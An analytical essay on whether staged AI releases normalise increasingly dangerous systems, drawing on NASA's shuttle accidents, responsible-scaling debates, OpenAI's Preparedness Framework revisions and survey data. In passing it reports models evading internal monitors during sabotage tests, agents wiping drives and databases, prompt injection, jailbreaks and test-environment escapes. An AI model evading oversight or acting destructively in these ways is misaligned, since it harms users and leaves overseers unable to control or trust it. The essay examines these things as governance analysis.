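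OpenAI had already responded to some of this, saying that it had to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that embedded assessments did not yet have standard rules. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and Altman had not given a date for full access. OpenAI also intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 and show it how test results affect release decisions. Companies have kept this hidden since GPT-2, so the assessment could be the most useful of them all if it goes ahead.

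### The statements of November 30

On November 30, Dario Amodei proposed laws on the pace of frontier AI development. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The Greek technology site Infocom describes their plan, drawing partly on TechCrunch's reporting.

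Under the plan, developers would agree on a series of capability limits. Before exceeding a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. All companies would follow the same rules, so a careful one would not fall behind. The plan resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that the limits would apply to general ability as well as to particular dangers such as biological weapons.

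To measure general ability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

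Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, but it is harder to use as a limit. The result depends on the text a company chooses and how its model divides that text into tokens, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures. He also said that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity history to help start a common measure, but the figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't verify them.

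For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Two weeks earlier, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. The proposal sets no threshold for monitoring, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's newest model would have passed. It also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

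Anthropic said it was delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic said it had made this decision independently of any safety incident. OpenAI, by contrast, described its own pause as a safety measure that had made it lose ground to competitors, and said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards.

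Anthropic's promise of a six-week delay is specific, but the delay ends on a date rather than when Anthropic meets a goal. To check it, an outsider would need to know when pre-training was due to begin and when it actually began, and only Anthropic has those dates. OpenAI's proposal would instead make progress depend on evidence of safety, but it has no date, no numbers and nobody to check it.

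## 2023 to 2026: The objection that gradual release makes powerful systems seem normal

In 2019, OpenAI took nine months to decide to release a model that wrote plausible news stories to the public. In 2026, it released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. According to one objection, gradual release helps explain the difference. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, people may accept a system they would have refused if it had arrived all at once.

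The objection combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Small steps hide a large total change.
- Repeated safe outcomes lower the standard of proof, so people ask for less evidence before each new release.
- Phrases such as "responsible scaling" present continued scaling, meaning the building of ever more powerful models, as already settled.

Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, made versions of the last two claims in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), which he posted as simeon_c a month after Anthropic published its first such policy. Others have made the claim about small steps, and some of the best evidence for it comes from developers.

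### "Pretty used to it"

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, gave lawmakers three statements about AI and told them that one was a lie. According to AIGG's *Creeping in*, the statements were that industry will take everything it can, that we will get used to it, and that this will be for our benefit. Hartzog was warning about AI in general, not staged releases, but the objection to gradual release is also that people will get used to powerful systems.

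In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same process and welcomed it. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that after some initial shock "most of us are pretty used to" AI, and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum customers expect. He compared progress to a curve that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and hoped to scale "uneventfully" through superintelligence.

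That November, OpenAI made a similar remark about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people chatting with it by text can't tell it from a human. AI had passed the popular version of the test, and many at the company "thought it was a little strange how much daily life just kept going". OpenAI expected daily life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" even as AI improved rapidly.

These statements show that OpenAI's leaders expected people to get used to AI, but not that the company releases models in steps to dull alarm. In his essay, Altman also asked for an early public conversation about the limits society should set. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter essay, described Altman's essay as an attempt to "normalize the supernormal" and calm a worried public, but acknowledged that this was a guess about his motive.

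It is also doubtful that people are used to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that people mostly find ways to ignore it because they are busy. OpenAI partly agreed in its November post, calling the gap between what most people used AI for and what it could do "immense". People who use a chatbot only to look up recipes are used to that, but they have formed no view of a model that can break into a web browser.

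Small steps can add up quickly when people compare each model only with the one before. Suppose that each release carries 15% more risk than the last, and that nobody objects to an increase that small. After ten releases, the risk is

1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4

times what it was at the start, although nobody ever approved a fourfold increase. The figures are invented, but the method of comparison is real. OpenAI's published case for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 relied heavily on its doing about as well as GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests.

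### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The claim about safe outcomes draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found gas damage to the seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any.

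According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the seals as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from its own safety standards so often that the departures become ordinary. Each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. They judged new damage against what they had accepted last time, not the original design, and, as Vaughan put it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

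Vaughan's *System Effects* compares Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it, and explains how careful people could make the same mistake twice. Sometimes a flight without damage followed a damaged one, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Damage that appeared on flight after flight began to look like a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA also had a schedule to keep. It paused flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

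Everyone at NASA knew about the seals and the foam, but the officials who reviewed each launch relied on analysis from the project teams, so they tended to approve what those teams had already accepted. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it didn't require anyone to hide anything.

NASA's record before Challenger was 24 launches without losing a shuttle. That sounds reassuring, but if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe ones in a row would still have been

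0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%

At 95% confidence, 24 successes rule out only a risk above about 12% per launch.

Campos applied the same reasoning to AI in 2023, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped investigate the accident. Feynman warned that unless engineers completely understand a fault, it may cause a catastrophe next time even if it has not caused one yet. Campos's examples of such faults were the threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made to users after months of testing, and jailbreaks, which no company could reliably prevent.

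Campos also asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level would cause human extinction. Some put it above 1%, and the highest estimate was 5%. This was an informal poll of people Campos knew, so it is weak evidence. But the 18 months since Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections are little evidence against these estimates, because even a 5% annual risk would leave about a 93% chance of getting through 18 months safely.

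### Rehberger's application to AI

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an Embrace The Red essay about companies that let language models act without anyone checking their output. A model can misunderstand its instructions, or follow hidden ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, which is called prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop their checks because "it worked last time". In a passage that Willison (2025) singled out, Rehberger argues that these companies mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

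Rehberger's best example is how the warnings on AI products have changed. Chatbots tell users that AI can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, companies were selling agents with a warning that the agent itself might compromise the customer's computer. By then, agents had formatted hard drives and wiped a working database.

Rehberger writes about how companies use models, not how developers decide to release them. Extending the argument to releases requires the further claim that a year of mostly trouble-free agents makes a developer demand less proof before releasing a stronger one.

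### Where the comparison with NASA fits and where it fails

The comparison fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 well. As at NASA, people had seen warning signs, but those who could have acted did not realise how serious the signs were. OpenAI later said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training runs and other uses of models with tools had no such monitoring.

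NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it inspected the programme only at long intervals and depended on NASA's engineers to tell it what was serious. Outside testers of AI models are similarly limited, because they often get only a few days and rely on the developer for access.

The comparison works less well for the release of stronger models. Damage to an O-ring violated NASA's design, but a model that gets better at hacking violates nothing, because developers are trying to build more capable models. Only faults such as jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and false reports count as deviance in Vaughan's sense.

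NASA also flew much the same shuttle each time, so it could learn something about the next flight from the last. AI developers change the model with every release, which makes a clean record even less informative about the next release.

The biggest difference is that AI developers have loud critics and publish many of their own warning signs, whereas at NASA the belief that the shuttle was safe prevailed throughout the agency. But publishing a warning does not by itself prevent normalisation, since NASA also officially acknowledged the danger before accepting it. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The disclosure was honest and gave critics information they could use. It would also fit Vaughan's cycle if OpenAI came to treat that level of evasion as the baseline for its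 next model.

### The phrase "responsible scaling"

Campos thought the name "responsible scaling policy" implied, before anyone had run the safety tests, that a developer would go on scaling and that the only question was how. Campos asked whether any result from Anthropic's research on biological risk could make the company stop for two years. Campos also proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and adding a notice to each that its authors could not show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risks. Some campaigners for a pause called the policies safety-washing.

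Two defenders replied that a good policy of this kind makes a pause more likely. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that such policies create urgency about protections and raise the chance of a pause if the protections are not ready. He added that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no equally concrete policy.

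In a comment on Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. Campos doubted that companies would strengthen them without government intervention, and feared that policymakers would copy a weak version into law because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. Hubinger instead expected the policies to make stronger regulation easier, and expected many more chances to pass it as AI grew in economic importance.

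Three years later, each had been partly right. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and led the rewrite, said bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal, which supports Campos's reading of the name. But California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state might not have done so if companies had not already written their own. As Campos feared, the law lets each company decide what its framework requires.

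Other phrases have the same slant. OpenAI called its September 2026 post on a model with Critical hacking abilities *Path to Astra*, which makes the release sound like a destination. The text of OpenAI's posts sometimes leaves the outcome more open. In its November 2025 post, the company said that research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. It is hard to know how much such phrases influence anyone. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same policy under Campos's name for it and under Anthropic's, then asking what they think would happen if a model failed its tests.

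### What "Critical" required in 2023 and in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework offers a more direct test of whether standards have slipped, because the company stated in 2023 what it would do about a Critical model and had to act on one in 2026. The first column below comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and the second from the April 2025 version, under which OpenAI released Astra.

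| | December 2023 | April 2025, applied in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | In all software projects | In many well-defended, critical systems |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to Medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

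OpenAI made the first row stricter, so the newer wording triggers the protections sooner. No model could exploit every piece of software in the world, so Astra could hardly have met this condition under the 2023 wording. It might have met the alternative condition, which concerns planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in 2023 that the Critical thresholds seemed too high.

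The requirements for release became looser. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released a Critical model only after retesting it with its safeguards in place, using the strongest attacks it knew, and rating it Medium. In cybersecurity, Medium meant roughly that the model could make a human attacker more than twice as fast at key tasks. A model that could still develop high-value attacks on well-defended systems by itself would have been rated High, and OpenAI could not have released it. The newer standard, "sufficiently minimise", has no such scale. OpenAI has not published a rating of Astra with its safeguards on, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have passed the older test.

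The 2023 framework also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not begin tasks that dangerous unless explicitly told to. Astra might not have met this requirement, because Apollo Research did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in tests to be substantial evidence.

Development is harder to judge. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, summed up the old Critical level as the point to stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. That is stricter than the 2023 text, which let development continue if safeguards brought the rating down to High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that in the 2025 version OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI was still defining some of its new security requirements in August 2026, while part of Astra's training continued under stricter controls.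 Outsiders can't tell whether it had specified enough by then to satisfy its own rule.

OpenAI's protections did improve, however. By Astra's release, it was monitoring all the model's tool use, had isolated risky research from the internet more strictly, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. In 2023, none of these measures was in place for every model. OpenAI had also loosened its release rule 16 months before applying it to Astra, so it did not change the rule at the last minute to let that model through. It had warned in 2023 that its thresholds were speculative and that it would refine them.

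OpenAI did much more to protect Astra than it had done for any earlier model, but it also weakened its rule by replacing a test that the model could fail with its own judgement. Normalisation could explain that change, and so could a sincere belief that the old ratings were too crude.

### What surveys can show

If gradual release makes people less alarmed, public concern should fall as people see more releases, or at least not rise as models get stronger. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% of about 10,300 people in November 2021, 52% of about 11,200 in summer 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and 50% of about 5,000 in June 2025.

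Worry rose after ChatGPT, the best-known AI release in history, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. The flat figures from 2023 to 2025 are ambiguous. Models became much stronger in those two years, but people did not become more worried. This could be because they had got used to AI, or because most people who were inclined to worry already did. Support was low in any case. A Pew survey cited in the newsletter essay on Altman found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts.

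Pew's question can't isolate the effect of release announcements. Over the same years, people also heard about job losses, faked videos and cheating in schools. The question is also about AI in daily life, not about the most powerful models.

An experiment could come closer to testing the objection. Researchers could show half the participants six announcements in order, each for a slightly stronger model, and show the other half only the last. Both groups would then say whether the company should release the final model. If the first group approved more often, seeing the earlier announcements would have made a difference. The researchers would also need to test what participants had understood, because the first group might approve for a good reason, such as having read that earlier safeguards worked.

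In September 2026, public attention to AI risk surged, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. People could evidently still react after seven years of gradual releases. But they may pay attention without being concerned, and Coxon's resignation seems to have attracted more attention than the release of a Critical model in the same month.

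The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 offers a precedent. *Warning shots* recounts that most Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet atom bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August, but none of it had registered deeply until the satellite was overhead. This supports the claim that people overlook a series of small steps, but it also suggests that they can suddenly start paying attention.

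### Whether secrecy would be any better

Defenders of gradual release reply that people who had never used these systems would be less informed and no more alert. If OpenAI had kept every model since GPT-2 private and then revealed Astra, the public would have had no experience to judge it by. This familiar argument for iterative deployment is strong if people learn from the models they are given, but OpenAI's remark about the immense gap between what models can do and how people use them suggests that many don't.

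Secrecy can also normalise a system inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Employees who work with a model every day may stop noticing what would surprise an outsider, and while the model is secret, no outsider can point it out. Vaughan found this at NASA, where only outsiders saw flying with damaged parts as deviant, and only after the accidents.

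Another reply is that AI may deserve to seem normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and counts even electricity and the internet as normal in this sense. If that is right, people who have calmed down about AI have corrected a mistake. But whether a model deserves to seem normal depends on what it can do, not on how long people have lived with it. OpenAI has said that superintelligence might develop too fast for society to adjust in the usual way. In July 2026, days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). A company that believes this can't also rely on the argument that its technology is normal.

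### Telling adaptation from habituation

People can look equally calm about a danger whether they have adapted to it or only got used to it. Adaptation means they have changed what they do and so reduced the danger to themselves, whereas habituation means their reaction has faded while the danger has stayed the same or grown.

Suppose staff at two banks no longer panic about AI programs that can copy a customer's voice. At one bank, staff now end any call asking for a large transfer and ring the customer back on a known number. At the other, staff have heard about voice copying for three years but have never experienced it. A survey would find the same low level of worry at both banks, even though only the first has become safer.

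| What to look at | Adaptation | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | People have taken new precautions, and tests show that they work | People do what they did before |
| Reaction to a new kind of danger | Strong, because they are still watching for changes | Weak, because it sounds like the last warning |
| Standard for the next release | Fixed in advance, or changed for stated reasons | Whatever the last release achieved |
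| Losses | They fall, or grow more slowly than attacks | They stay low only until somebody attacks |

The evidence on AI is mixed. Project Glasswing led software makers to adapt by repairing real flaws, but Anthropic's model found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it could still react to a bad result. However, it did not publish the standard it had applied to that model or to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released.

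The best way to notice that a standard has changed is to keep applying the old one. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to rewrite the framework, which barely covers dangers during training. It could also keep rating each new model, with its safeguards in place, on the 2023 scale. If a model passed the new rules and failed the old ones, the company would have to explain why the new rules were better.
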